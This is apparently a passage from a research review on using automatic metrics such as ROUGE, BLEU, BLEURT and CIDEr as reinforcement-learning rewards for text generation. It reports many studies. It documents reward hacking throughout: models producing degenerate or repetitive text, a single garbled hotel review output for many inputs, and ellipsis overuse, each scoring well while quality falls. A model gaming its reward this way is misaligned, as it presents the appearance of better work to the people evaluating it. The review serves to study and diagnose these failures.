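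Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, compared two rewards for the same summariser, in which one component selects sentences from a news article and another rewrites them. They trained the selecting component either on ROUGE or on a reward model, a network trained on 2,500 human ratings to predict human judgements. Three people then rated summaries of 20 articles from 1 to 3. The ROUGE version averaged 1.75 and the reward-model version 2.20, although the ROUGE version had higher ROUGE scores. The ROUGE version also produced six summaries with redundant sentences, compared with two for the reward-model version. The comparison did not include a version without reinforcement learning, so it shows that ROUGE was the worse of the two rewards but does not show whether training on ROUGE made the summaries worse than before.

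A second comparison in the same paper suggests how length can raise the score. It involves two existing systems, both trained on ROUGE, that select sentences without rewriting them. The system with the higher ROUGE-1 score (41.5 against 40.0) had the lower average human rating (1.66 against 2.27). Böhm and colleagues attribute its higher ROUGE score to its longer summaries (94.5 tokens against 83.4), because ROUGE scores tend to rise with length in this range. The systems differ in other ways too, so length may not be the whole explanation.

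### Higher BLEU without better-rated translations

In translation, reinforcement learning on a single metric has usually not visibly changed human ratings. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) trained English–French models with supervised learning, then refined them with reinforcement learning on a sentence-level BLEU score. This refinement raised the test-set BLEU of a combination of eight models from 40.35 to 41.16. People fluent in both languages then rated translations of 500 sentences on a scale from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). The average rating was 4.46 before reinforcement learning and 4.44 after.

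The paper offers three possible reasons: the sample was small, the gain in BLEU was small, or BLEU does not match what readers value. A rough calculation suggests that the first two matter. An older phrase-based system in the same test had a BLEU score of 37.0 and a rating of 3.87, so the switch to neural translation raised ratings by about 0.18 points per BLEU point. At that rate, a gain of 0.81 BLEU would raise ratings by 0.14 points, which could easily go undetected in a sample of 500 sentences. The ratings were also imperfect, since raters gave a full 6 to one translation that, according to the paper, contains grammatical mistakes and changes the meaning. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that BLEU training helps, and only weak evidence that it is useless. Google left reinforcement learning out of its later experiments on production data.

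Another reason to expect little from reinforcement learning is that much of the real improvement it brought was available more easily by adjusting how the program searches for translations. Google's program uses the model's probabilities in this search, and the researchers had added two corrections, one for length and one for leaving out parts of the source. On the development data, the corrections raised a supervised model's BLEU score from 30.3 to 31.4, but raised the score of a model trained with reinforcement learning only from 32.0 to 32.2. The researchers attribute the smaller gain to reinforcement learning having already taught the model to translate the whole sentence.

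Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021), in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, asked whether a learned metric makes a better target. They fine-tuned translation models on either the learned metric BLEURT or a smoothed version of BLEU. They generated ten translations with the model, used the metric to find the best and the worst, and updated the model to widen the gap between its own scores for these two. This method is not a policy gradient.

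Training on BLEU raised BLEU by only 0.1 to 0.9 points across four language pairs. Training on BLEURT had a much larger effect on BLEURT. For Japanese–English, the average BLEURT score rose from 0.154 to 0.202, while BLEU fell from 28.81 to 20.75. Crowd workers compared pairs of translations for adequacy (whether the meaning is right), fluency and coverage (whether anything is missing). Each pair of models was compared 50 times for each of three source languages, and the majority of three workers decided each comparison. The table gives the combined shares of wins and losses for the first model named, and the rest were ties.

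| Comparison | Adequacy | Fluency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT reward vs no reward | 24% / 22% | 21% / 21% | 23% / 17% |
| BLEU reward vs no reward | 26% / 16% | 21% / 17% | 22% / 16% |
| BLEURT reward vs BLEU reward | 27% / 23% | 23% / 23% | 25% / 22% |

Shu and colleagues conclude that BLEURT training improves adequacy and coverage, but their results support this only weakly. With at most 150 comparisons per row, the BLEURT model's lead over the model without a reward is about three translations on adequacy and nine on coverage. The model trained on BLEU had the same lead on coverage and a larger but still small lead of about 15 translations on adequacy.

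In the Japanese results, BLEURT rose by 31% in relative terms, yet the workers preferred the new translations on adequacy in 26% of cases and the old ones in 29%. That fits the definition of mild metric gaming. But BLEU also fell by eight points without any clear loss of quality. Shu and colleagues examined 40 translations for which BLEURT had risen and BLEU had fallen sharply, and judged 25 to be better than before, 10 similar and 5 worse. So a fall in an overlap metric outside the reward is not good evidence of gaming, at least when the reward is a learned metric that gives credit for paraphrase.

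BLEURT also has weaknesses. In an example the team constructed, two translations differ only in a surname and are about equally good, but their BLEURT scores are far apart.

### Rewards that need no reference

A programmer can also use automatic tests to reward a text for being useful or fluent, without comparing it with a human version. Hosking and Riedel (2019), in *Evaluating Rewards for Question Generation Models*, tried this on a system that reads a passage with a marked answer and writes a question to fit. One reward was the score of a separate question-answering program that tried to recover the answer from the generated question. Another was the question's fluency, measured by how predictable its wording was to a language model. They fine-tuned the system with REINFORCE while keeping the supervised objective.

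Each reward had an obvious exploit. For a passage about the founders of the Methodist church, the model trained on the question-answering reward wrote "who in anglicans ?", which points to the right place in the passage but is barely a question. The model trained on the fluency reward kept repeating "according to the writings of the church 's founders", because a phrase that has just occurred is easy to predict. On the test set, training on the question-answering reward improved the question-answering score by 3.9 points but raised the language model's perplexity by 226, meaning that the wording became much less predictable.

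Hosking and Riedel did not have people rate these two models. They chose a model trained on both rewards, and another that also had a reward for passing as human-written. Three workers per question scored fluency and relevance from 1 to 5:

| Questions from | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.67 | 4.72 |
| Model before reward training | 3.34 | 3.12 |
| Model trained on both rewards | 3.05 | 2.75 |
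| Model with the third reward added | 2.89 | 2.82 |

Trained on both rewards, the model improved on both automatic scores and avoided the collapse in fluency that the question-answering reward alone had caused. People still rated its questions lower than the starting model's. The second reward prevented the crudest exploit, but the model still wrote questions such as "who are the writings of the church 's founders?"

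Across all the rated questions, the question-answering score correlated with human relevance ratings at 0.44, and the fluency score correlated with human fluency ratings at 0.36. Most of this correlation came from terrible questions, which had low scores. A high score did not distinguish a good question from a mediocre one. Hosking and Riedel suggest using such scores to filter or rerank a model's outputs rather than to train the model. *Exploring Question-Specific Rewards for Generating Deep Questions* (2020) reports that human ratings of questions on 200 documents also did not correlate well with the overlap metrics BLEU-4, METEOR or ROUGE-L.

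### Telling good outputs from mediocre ones

A metric that ranks systems well can still be a poor reward. ROUGE ranks summarisers reliably when averaged over many articles, but training with the self-critical method or GRPO is a harder task, because the advantage depends on which of several outputs for the same input scores higher. Böhm and colleagues tested the metrics on this kind of comparison, using human ratings of five summaries for each of 500 news articles. They called a summary good if its average rating was at least 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1, and it was among the best two of the five.

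Only 39% of the summaries that ROUGE-L rated as good were good by this standard, and it identified 43% of the good ones. BLEU-4 did little better, at 41% and 45%. Ties aside, at most two of the five summaries can be good, so a randomly chosen summary would be good at most 40% of the time. The metrics may therefore have identified the best summaries only slightly better than chance, although their overall correlation with the ratings was clearly positive, at about 0.3.

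Predicting which text people will prefer gets harder as the texts improve. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained OpenAI's language models to summarise Reddit posts, using a reward model based on human comparisons. When people compared two summaries from the supervised models, ROUGE gave the one they preferred a higher score about 57% of the time. For summaries from the model trained on human feedback, which people liked better, this fell to about 50%, no better than chance, while the reward model still agreed with people 62% of the time. This fits the theory, in which the covariance between metric and quality can fall as the outputs change. People did not always agree with each other either, and the labellers' choices matched the researchers' 77% of the time.

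More recent figures for BLEU look far better. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 889 requests that people had put to chatbots, each with two answers and a record of which one the user preferred. Several language models wrote reference answers. With five references, BLEU picked the preferred answer 74.2% of the time. An 8-billion-parameter reward model reached 76.7%, and a larger one 75.6% or 77.6% (the paper gives both figures). The very crude rule of always choosing the longer answer was right 65.1% of the time, about nine points less than BLEU.

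The gap between 50% and 74% probably arises because two answers from different chatbots differ more in quality than two summaries from the same well-trained model, and larger differences are easier to detect. It is not evidence that BLEU is much better than ROUGE, since Chang and colleagues found that ROUGE-L agreed with people about as often as BLEU did on their data. Reinforcement learning has to compare answers from the same model, so 74% probably overstates how well BLEU would do as a reward.

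### BLEU as a reward for instruction following

Even so, BLEU worked as a reward. Chang and colleagues used GRPO with BLEU as the reward to train three language models on 5,000 requests, mostly writing tasks. They chose the requests for which the untrained model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. For comparison, they trained the same models with the 8-billion-parameter reward model in place of BLEU, and with supervised training on the reference answers. The table shows the average score on four benchmarks for following instructions. The Llama model's starting point already included some supervised training.

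| Model | Start | Supervised | Reward model | BLEU reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 45.9 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 36.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | 31.6 | 32.2 |

BLEU training improved all three models. It beat supervised training on the same requests for the two Qwen models but not for Llama, and it came close to training on the reward model throughout. Reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain the gains, because random rewards raised the larger Qwen model's average by only one point and lowered the smaller one's by more than four. Human evaluators rated the BLEU-trained models' answers on par with those of models trained on the reward model, and the paper also reports that the BLEU-trained models' answers were better grounded in fact.

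This is the best evidence against the view that an overlap metric always makes a bad reward. Chang and colleagues argue that BLEU detects properties that matter for such requests. In one of their examples, a user asks for the world's population in 2000 in two languages. The better answer gets the higher BLEU score because it shares the figure 6.1 and the language headings with the reference. BLEU did poorly on mathematics, probably because the same result can be written in many ways. They also found that the average of BLEU and a reward model agreed with users more often than either did alone, which suggests that their errors partly differ. They measured this agreement on existing answers, and the average could behave differently as a reward.

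### What decides the outcome

These studies differ in task, model and metric, so comparing them cannot isolate a cause. A few varied one factor at a time, and together they suggest four influences.

**The starting model.** A weak model can raise its score by fixing faults that readers also notice. Once the easy faults are gone, more of any further gain in the score has to come from differences that readers don't care about. The larger Qwen model had much room for real improvement, since it scored 34.3 before training, against 51.2 for the version that its developer had fully trained to follow instructions. Google's translator had less room, with a human rating of 4.46 against 4.82 for the reference translations. Shu and colleagues suspect that supervised training had already made their translations fluent, which would explain why fluency did not improve.

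**The amount of optimisation.** Stiennon and colleagues varied this directly, though by selection and not by training on ROUGE. They applied best-of-N sampling, with N up to 2,048, to a supervised model and asked people to compare the selected summaries with the references. Selecting by ROUGE reached its best quality sooner than selecting by a reward model, and that best was substantially lower. Heavier selection by ROUGE then made the summaries worse. The KL divergence from the starting model under this procedure is at most

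$$\ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

which is about 1.2 for 8 samples and 6.6 for 2,048. The whole rise and fall therefore took place within a fairly small distance of the starting model. With reward models as the target, best-of-N and PPO gave summaries of similar quality at the same average reward, but PPO had moved further from the starting model to get there. If the same holds for ROUGE, a limit on KL divergence that is safe for one method says little about the other.

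When Paulus and colleagues added a supervised term to the loss and changed nothing else, readability rose from 4.18 to 7.04. But a supervised term is not enough by itself. Ratings did not change when Google used a similar mixed objective, and they fell when Hosking and Riedel kept the supervised objective. How much the term helps presumably depends on its weight relative to the reward and on how good the supervised model is.

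An overlap metric such as ROUGE can be no better than the reference summaries it compares outputs with. When Stiennon and colleagues had people rate CNN/Daily Mail summaries from 1 to 7, the references averaged 5.54, while copying the first three sentences of the article averaged 6.23. Length explains part of the difference, but after adjusting for it, the copied sentences were still slightly ahead, at 5.68. The team examined 20 cases in which the reference scored far below the copied sentences. In 13 the reference left out a key point, often because its writer assumed that the reader had seen the headline, and in 10 it contained information that was not in the article. Training on ROUGE with such references rewards a summariser for matching their omissions and for guessing at facts missing from the article.

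Chang and colleagues kept BLEU as the metric and varied the references. With a single reference from a strong language model such as GPT-4o, BLEU agreed with users more than 72% of the time. With one from a very small model, it agreed 60.9% of the time, less often than always choosing the longer answer did. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also a strong model, but its references were about 4.5 times as long as the answers being compared, and agreement dropped to 69.5%, probably because so many unmatched words hid the difference between the two answers.

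## Controlled tests of where single-metric gains come from

BLEU can rise after training on BLEU for reasons unrelated to what BLEU measures. For example, reinforcement learning tends to make a model more certain of its choices, and this alone may raise the score. Researchers cannot tell from human ratings before and after training which part of the set-up caused a change, so some have altered one part, such as the reward or the data behind it, and compared the results.

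### A constant reward

Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, trained a German–English translation model with REINFORCE. Using BLEU as the reward raised the model's BLEU score on test data from 30.31 to 30.73. When the team instead gave every output a reward of 1, regardless of quality, the score rose to 30.72.

A constant reward carries no information about which translation is better, and its average update is zero, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline does not bias training. Choshen and colleagues attribute the gains seen with such a reward to what they call the peakiness effect, in which words that are already likely gain probability in a short run, whatever the reward. Suppose a model gives one word a probability of 0.9 at some point in a sentence. With a constant reward of 1, each draw of this word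 raises its raw score by 0.1, and each draw of any other word lowers it by 0.9. The word is drawn nine times as often as all the others together, so the changes cancel on average. But training rarely returns to the same point in the same sentence more than a few times. The probability that five draws all produce the likely word is $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$, and in that case its score only rises.

The translation model did become more certain after training on BLEU. Its average entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over the possible next words, fell from 3.45 to 2.82. The team also subtracted a constant from the reward so that it averaged zero. This normally speeds up REINFORCE, but here it stopped the model from learning, as one would expect if the gain came from raising the probability of every sampled word.

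A simulation tested whether the reward could teach the model to prefer a better word. One target word received a reward of 2, the ten words the model initially favoured received 1, and all others received 0. Within 100,000 updates, the target became the most probable word only if it had started in second place. When the real translation model did not rank the right word first, it ranked that word fourth or lower about half the time. REINFORCE in this form can apparently correct few errors except those where the right word already ranks close to first.

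The link from certainty to BLEU is the weakest part of the argument. It relies on earlier work in which sharpening a language model's distribution improved its scores. Choshen and colleagues do not report testing whether sharpening their own model without reinforcement learning would raise BLEU.

### The same test with more to learn

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, repeated the test in two situations. In one, the model had already learned from IWSLT14, the collection of translated talks later used for reinforcement learning. In the other, it had learned only from a different collection, so it had much more left to learn. All rewards except the constant one were based on BLEU.

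They also tried minimum risk training, which draws several translations of a sentence (five here), rescales their probabilities to add up to one, and maximises the average reward weighted by them. Like GRPO, it compares outputs for the same input. The table gives BLEU on held-out talks, averaged over three runs. The last column shows how much the average probability of the model's top-ranked word rose in the new domain.

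| Training | BLEU, same domain | BLEU, new domain | Rise in top word's probability, new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.12 | 20.35 | – |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 | 115% |
| BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 | 89% |
| BLEU reward with average baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 | 95% |
| Minimum risk training | 34.68 | 27.08 | 104% |

In the new domain, the constant reward sharpened the distribution most but gained nothing, while the informative rewards added 2.3 to 6.7 BLEU points. Sharpening therefore cannot explain those gains. Exposure to the new sentences cannot explain them either, since training the model on its own translations of the talks also left BLEU at 20.35. Rewards that could be negative helped considerably. Shifting the BLEU reward to a range from −0.5 to 0.5 gave a score of 23.50, almost a point more than the unshifted reward, with slightly less sharpening.

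The constant-reward model has exactly the same BLEU as the starting model in all three runs and at every search setting, even though its probabilities had changed a great deal. Perhaps no later version did better on the validation data, so the reported score is the starting model's own. If so, the constant reward may have made the translations worse.

The same-domain results are closer to the original experiment. The constant reward did not help there either, but the best method gained only about half a BLEU point, so there was little improvement to explain. Kiegeland and Kreutzer suggest that this small margin accounts for the earlier finding. The reward does seem to matter when the model still has something to learn from it. But because BLEU was both the reward and the evaluation metric, these experiments establish only that the reward caused BLEU to rise, which would also be true if the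 model were gaming the metric.

### Random rewards in current language models

The same puzzle has returned in training language models to solve mathematics problems, where the reward normally depends on whether the answer is right. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, describes an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the standard MATH-500 test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse under random rewards, and the Qwen model's gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test.

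One explanation is that the Qwen model had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise attributes the gains to shortcuts through memorised answers. Another explanation is clipping, a limit on how far one update can change a token's probability, which may strengthen behaviours the model already has. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) concludes that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy, a result close to the peakiness effect. The review also cites work that finds the effect of clipping too small to matter, and treats the question as open.

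*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports a cleaner comparison. Two versions of an OLMo-2 model, saved at different stages of its original training, were trained further on identical stored answers with identical random rewards. The results differed, so the answers and rewards alone cannot explain them. A control run with a meaningless reward is therefore evidence only about the model used in that run. Chang and colleagues included such runs for both of their Qwen models, which considerably strengthens their case for BLEU as a reward.

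### Known flaws in the reward's training data

When the reward is a trained network, researchers can put a flaw into its training data and see whether the text generator learns to exploit it. Pang and colleagues did this in the Sudoku experiment with mislabelled grids ending in 7, one of three experiments they ran. Sudoku suits this test because a program can check with certainty whether a grid is valid.

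| Flaw in the classifier's training data | Classifier's test accuracy | Valid grids from the generator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% of grids mislabelled as valid, all ending in 7 | 99.3% | under 15% |
| Almost all invalid grids repeat a digit in the last nine cells | 99.9% | about 7% early in training |
| All grids end in 1 | 96.5% | under 10% |

In the first experiment, the classifier accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that the team tried. Its test accuracy was high only because such grids were rare in the test data. In the second experiment, all the labels were correct, but 99.9% of the random invalid grids happened to have a repeated digit near the end, so checking for repeats there was enough to classify them. The generator learned to avoid repeats near the end and got the rest of the grid wrong. Its invalid grids earned an average reward of 0.983, compared with 0.999 for valid ones.

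The third experiment left invalid grids ending in digits other than 1 out of the classifier's training data. The classifier wrongly accepted 659 of 1,000 such grids, but only one of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 1. Accuracy on test data drawn in the same way as the training data could not reveal this weakness.

Pang and colleagues found similar faults in real data. They trained a network to predict which words in a Chinese–English translation were free of errors, using translations in which experts had marked the errors. The experts had left 98.3% of ellipses unmarked, so the network gave "..." a reward close to 1. During reinforcement learning, the share of translations containing an ellipsis grew to more than three quarters. BLEU was 23.1 after supervised training and never exceeded 21.0 in any reinforcement learning run, although every run used a KL penalty.

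In other runs, the models overused different words. One repeated "conduct", as in "have been able to conduct the evidence", where the reference said that countries had reported evidence. Another began to overuse "in accordance with". Pang and colleagues suspect that banning particular words would only lead the model to overuse less obvious ones.

A reward that estimated whether a summary was faithful to a set of articles failed because its training data contained no summaries shorter than seven tokens. After reinforcement learning with this reward, more than 90% of the summaries had at most two tokens. Summaries that short are useless, even though they can hardly contradict an article.

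The Sudoku results show that a small flaw can ruin the output. They do not show how often this happens in practice, and Pang and colleagues say they set out to show that gaming exists, not that it is certain. The translation and summarisation examples are more realistic, but nobody planted those flaws, so the evidence that they caused the damage is less direct.

### Texts that a metric overrates

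Another approach is to look for bad text with a high score. In *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics*, Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia (2020) searched the training captions of several datasets for the single sentence that would get the highest BLEU score if used for every test item. For MSVD, a collection of short video clips, the sentence was "A man is playing". It scored 30.6, while a strong captioning model that used the videos scored 47.9.

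MSVD is an extreme case, because each clip has up to 41 human captions and a common phrase is likely to match one of them. On MSCOCO, which has five captions per image, the best single sentence scored 9.1, compared with 34.4 for a captioning model. CIDEr was much less vulnerable to the attack. "A man is playing" scored only 0.15 on it, compared with 0.78 for the strong model, because CIDEr gives common phrases little weight.

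The same team altered human captions to see which mistakes lower scores most. Replacing every "woman" with "man" lowered BLEU by only 0.3 points, while replacing every "a" with a meaningless placeholder lowered it by 10.75. Training on BLEU would therefore reward correct articles far more than correctly identifying the person in the caption.

A weakness in a metric matters for training only if exploiting it scores higher than what the model already writes. The single sentence "A man is playing" exposes a weakness in BLEU, but a good captioning model would lose reward by switching to it, so training on BLEU should not cause that switch.

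In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned translation models with minimum risk training on one metric at a time. When they trained an English–German model on BLEURT, its BLEURT score rose by 15% and its BLEU score fell to zero. The model had learned to output a garbled German hotel review, praising the location and the helpful staff, for many different inputs. Two nearly identical versions of this review made up 1,075 of the 3,003 test translations.

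The review scored 0.87 when the reference was "123", 0.90 when it was the letter "a", and 0.83 when it was an unrelated sentence about sunshine. BLEURT does not use the source text, so a sentence that scores well against any reference scores well for any input. Yan and colleagues traced the review's subject to the translation model's training data, which contain many hotel reviews. They suggest that BLEURT's training data may have a similar bias.

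BLEURT did not fail in this way in the three language pairs where the target language was English. In all three, training on BLEURT also raised scores on COMET, a learned metric that compares a translation with both the source and the reference. A metric can therefore work as a reward for one target language and fail badly for another. For English–German, the collapse did not occur when the team combined BLEURT with a second metric in the reward.

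BLEURT has problems even for translation into English. Pang and colleagues trained a German–English model with a smaller version of BLEURT as the reward, and its average score rose from 63.9 to 65.5. But translations of very long inputs became more repetitive as training went on. Among these, translations in which over 40% of the three-word sequences were repeats had an average BLEURT score of 42.7, compared with 42.3 for those with under 20%. Only 0.02% of the human-rated examples used to train BLEURT were as repetitive as the first group. An average over all test sentences could easily hide this fault.

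Newer learned metrics also have weaknesses. *Mending the Holes* (2026) collects bad translations that the learned metric MetricX scores too highly, and links them to reward hacking during reinforcement learning. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) tests COMET on 6,902 translations by swapping its inputs. The average score was 0.88 with the correct source and reference, 0.84 with the wrong source, and 0.45 with the wrong reference. If used as a reward, COMET would probably favour agreement with a faulty reference over faithfulness to the source, but this test involved no training.

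*Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (2026) trained models to rewrite texts so that translation systems would handle them badly. The rewrites that were hardest according to Sentinel, a learned score of translation difficulty, were slightly easier to translate than the originals according to COMET. Rewards based on COMET lowered translation quality on all the metrics. According to the paper, optimising for particular metrics can also make the wording monotonous, and one set of texts contained the phrase "high high" 1,965 times.

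### When several metrics rise together

Researchers often check a model trained on one metric by scoring it on others. Panagiaris, Hart and Gkatzia did this in *Improving the Naturalness and Diversity of Referring Expression Generation models* for referring expressions, short phrases such as "man with hand on chin" that pick out one object in a photo. On the RefCOCO dataset, training on CIDEr raised BLEU and METEOR more than training on either of those metrics directly. They report the same trend for RefCOCO+, a dataset whose phrases are not allowed to mention location, but later results in the paper contradict this. The table shows the effect of self-critical training on CIDEr for two of the four test sets.

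| Measure | RefCOCO, people: before | after | RefCOCO+, objects: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | 0.841 | 1.012 | 0.829 | 0.942 |
| BLEU (single words) | 0.542 | 0.593 | 0.409 | 0.282 |
| METEOR | 0.200 | 0.231 | 0.173 | 0.165 |
| Average length in words | 2.69 | 2.61 | 3.20 | 1.44 |
| Number of different words used | 121 | 76 | 229 | 99 |

For objects in RefCOCO+, the phrases shrank to less than half their former length, which probably explains much of the fall in BLEU, because BLEU has a brevity penalty. The vocabulary shrank on both test sets, even where all three metrics rose. Nobody asked people whether the new phrases still identified the right object, so it is unclear whether the shorter ones were worse or just more concise.

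A joint rise in BLEU, METEOR and CIDEr is weak evidence of better text, because all three use the same references. Learned metrics can share a source of error too. Yan and colleagues found that metrics built on the same pre-trained language model tended to move together during training. They point out that a metric may be unreliable even if training on it raises the others, because all of them may have an undiscovered defect. A fall in another metric is not conclusive either, as Shu and colleagues found when they manually checked the translations on which BLEU and BLEURT disagreed.

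*Meta Learning for Image Captioning* (Li, Chen and Liu, 2019) compared captions from a model trained on CIDEr with human ones. The model's "a little girl holding a cat in a of a" scored 1.48, higher than the 1.39 for a person's "girl with a yellow shirt holding a small cat". Li and colleagues explain that CIDEr penalises captions that are too short but gives little weight to common phrases, so filler such as "in a" can bring a caption up to length while barely lowering its score. Rennie and colleagues had already encountered the same kind of fragment.

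But a model can outscore people without gaming the metric. When Caglayan and colleagues scored each human MSCOCO caption against the other four, the human captions averaged 19.5 BLEU, while a captioning model scored 30.3 against the same number of references. People describe the same image in different ways, so a model that sticks to the most typical wording will match more of the references. The broken ending is therefore better evidence of gaming than the score.

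Li and colleagues also ran a test that does not depend on overlap with the references. They tried to identify each caption's image from among the test images, using the probability that the captioning model gave the caption for each image. A model trained on CIDEr plus SPICE (a metric that compares the objects and relations in a caption with those in the references) scored better than a supervised model on all four metrics below but did much worse on this test.

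| Measure | Supervised | CIDEr and SPICE reward |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 35.3 | 36.5 |
| METEOR | 26.8 | 27.5 |
| CIDEr | 110.2 | 120.4 |
| SPICE | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Caption ranks its own image first | 55.6% | 38.9% |

The reward-trained model wrote the same caption, "a dog jumping in the air to catch a frisbee", for two photos, one with the frisbee in the air and one with it in the dog's mouth. The supervised model's training included an extra term that encouraged distinctive captions, so comparing the two models probably overstates how much distinctiveness the reward removed.

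## Choosing reward weights by hand

The model that gave two photos the same frisbee caption was trained with CIDEr and SPICE as combined rewards. Combining metrics this way requires deciding how much each one counts. In a weighted sum, each weight corrects for scale, because one metric may give a good text 0.25 where another gives it 1.0. The weight also reflects how much of one quality the designer would give up for another. A weight of 5 can therefore mean that the designer considers a metric five times as important as the rest, or only that its scores are small.

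### How researchers have set their weights

In *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues corrected for scale in one reward but not in another. Their first reward combines the standard captioning metrics, with weights of 0.5 for BLEU-1 and BLEU-2, 1 for BLEU-3, BLEU-4 and CIDEr, 2 for ROUGE and 5 for METEOR. They chose these weights to give the metrics roughly the same magnitude, so that no aspect of quality would be neglected. For their supervised model, the weighted contributions are similar, at 0.95 for CIDEr, 1.06 for ROUGE, 1.26 for METEOR and 1.34 for the four BLEU scores together.

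Their other reward, SPIDEr, adds CIDEr and SPICE with equal weights, although CIDEr scores are typically about five times as large. People preferred the resulting captions to those from the first reward, but Liu, Zhu and colleagues write that a systematic search could find a better combination. The only effect of changing the weights that they mention is that more weight on SPICE would raise SPICE scores slightly and lower the other metrics.

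Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, rewarded a chatbot for replies that are easy to answer, that do not repeat its previous turn, and that fit the conversation. They weighted these rewards 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and gave no reason where they set the weights. The weights add up to 1, but each reward's influence also depends on its range, and the three rewards are logarithms with different ranges. If the similarity between two successive turns falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the reward for not repeating rises by about 0.12. If the probability of each word in a reply doubles, one part of the reward for fitting the conversation rises by about 0.69. After weighting, the second gain is nearly 12 times the first (0.35 against 0.03), although its weight is only twice as large.

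In *Sentence Simplification with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang and Lapata (2017) designed three rewards, each between 0 and 1. They gave a weight of 1 to simplicity, 0.25 to relevance (similarity in meaning to the original sentence) and 0.5 to fluency. They tuned these weights on Newsela, a collection of news articles that professional editors rewrote for children, and reused them on two Wikipedia datasets. They do not say which score they tuned the weights to maximise.

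Reusing the weights may have made the system delete too much on the larger Wikipedia dataset. People rated how well the final system preserved meaning at 3.07 out of 5 on Newsela, above the 2.81 for the editors' own simplifications. On Wikipedia the system scored 3.28, well below the 3.72 for human simplifications. Newsela's editors, who write for children, cut a lot of content, so a low weight on relevance may suit their articles better than Wikipedia's. The datasets differ in other ways too, so this is only a possible explanation.

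*Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues, 2019) fits its reward weights to human ratings. The reward combines ROUGE-L with two scores from a question-answering program, which reads a summary and tries to fill in names removed from sentences of the article. One score measures how closely the program's answers match the missing names, and the other is the probability it gives to the correct answer. The paper uses ridge regression, a linear fit that discourages large coefficients, to predict the geometric mean of the readability and relevance ratings. The weights were 0.8576 for ROUGE-L, 0.6413 for matching answers and 2.274 for the probability of the correct answer.

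Paulus and colleagues had collected the ratings for their three summarisers. One was trained on ROUGE-L alone, so the rated summaries included the broken sentences that ROUGE training can produce. A supervised model's summaries would have contained fewer such faults, and fitting the weights to their ratings would have given less reason to limit the weight on ROUGE-L.

The two papers also show how easy it is to misread a weight. Paulus and colleagues do not say how they found their mixing factor of 0.9984. Scialom and colleagues got better results with 0.5 and concluded that, with their reward, they did not need the supervised loss to keep summaries readable. Yet their factor nominally gives the supervised loss a larger role. At 0.5 the two losses have equal weight, while at 0.9984 the reinforcement learning loss has 624 times the weight of the supervised loss. Even these ratios are comparable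 only if the rewards are in the same units. Writing a ROUGE-L score of 0.38 as 38 out of 100 makes the reinforcement learning loss a hundred times larger.

Papers from 2026 usually give a reason for their weights, though often a brief one. *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* gives translation difficulty a weight of 1.0 and four rewards that protect the rewritten text weights of 0.2 to 0.8. These values gave a stable trade-off in preliminary experiments and were not tuned exhaustively. *Follow the Clues, Frame the Truth* (2026), which trains a model to recognise emotions and explain its evidence, rescales six rewards to between 0 and 1. It then uses a coarse grid search on validation data to choose weights of 4 for accuracy, 2 for each of two evidence rewards, 1 for citations, and 0.5 each for format and reasoning structure.

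*MedCaseAgent* (2026) tests how much the heuristic reward weights matter in a system that writes reports on rare diseases. Retraining from the same starting model with three other sets of weights gave average evaluation scores of at least 70.65, compared with 71.68 for the original weights. Removing the reward for identifying the source article lowered the average to 69.83. For this system, moderate changes to the weights mattered less than removing that reward, though three alternatives cover few of the possible combinations of six weights.

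### Influence depends on spread

The correlation between a reward and the advantage shows how much influence the reward has on an update. Suppose that training uses GRPO on a weighted sum, as *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) does with rewards for topic and length. Let metric $m_i$ have weight $w_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ among outputs for the same input, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the whole sum. GRPO subtracts the mean of the sum and divides by $\sigma$. If the metrics are uncorrelated and the group is large, the covariance of $m_i$ with the advantage $A$ is $w_i \sigma_i^2 / \sigma$. Dividing by $\sigma_i$ gives the correlation:

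$$\mathrm{Corr}(m_i, A) = \frac{w_i\, \sigma_i}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j w_j^2 \sigma_j^2}$$

A metric's influence is therefore proportional to its weight times its spread. Its average has no effect because the baseline removes it. For example, a fluency score that is always between 0.90 and 0.92 has a high average but barely distinguishes one output from another. The captioning weights equalised the metrics' average magnitudes, so they may not have equalised their influence.

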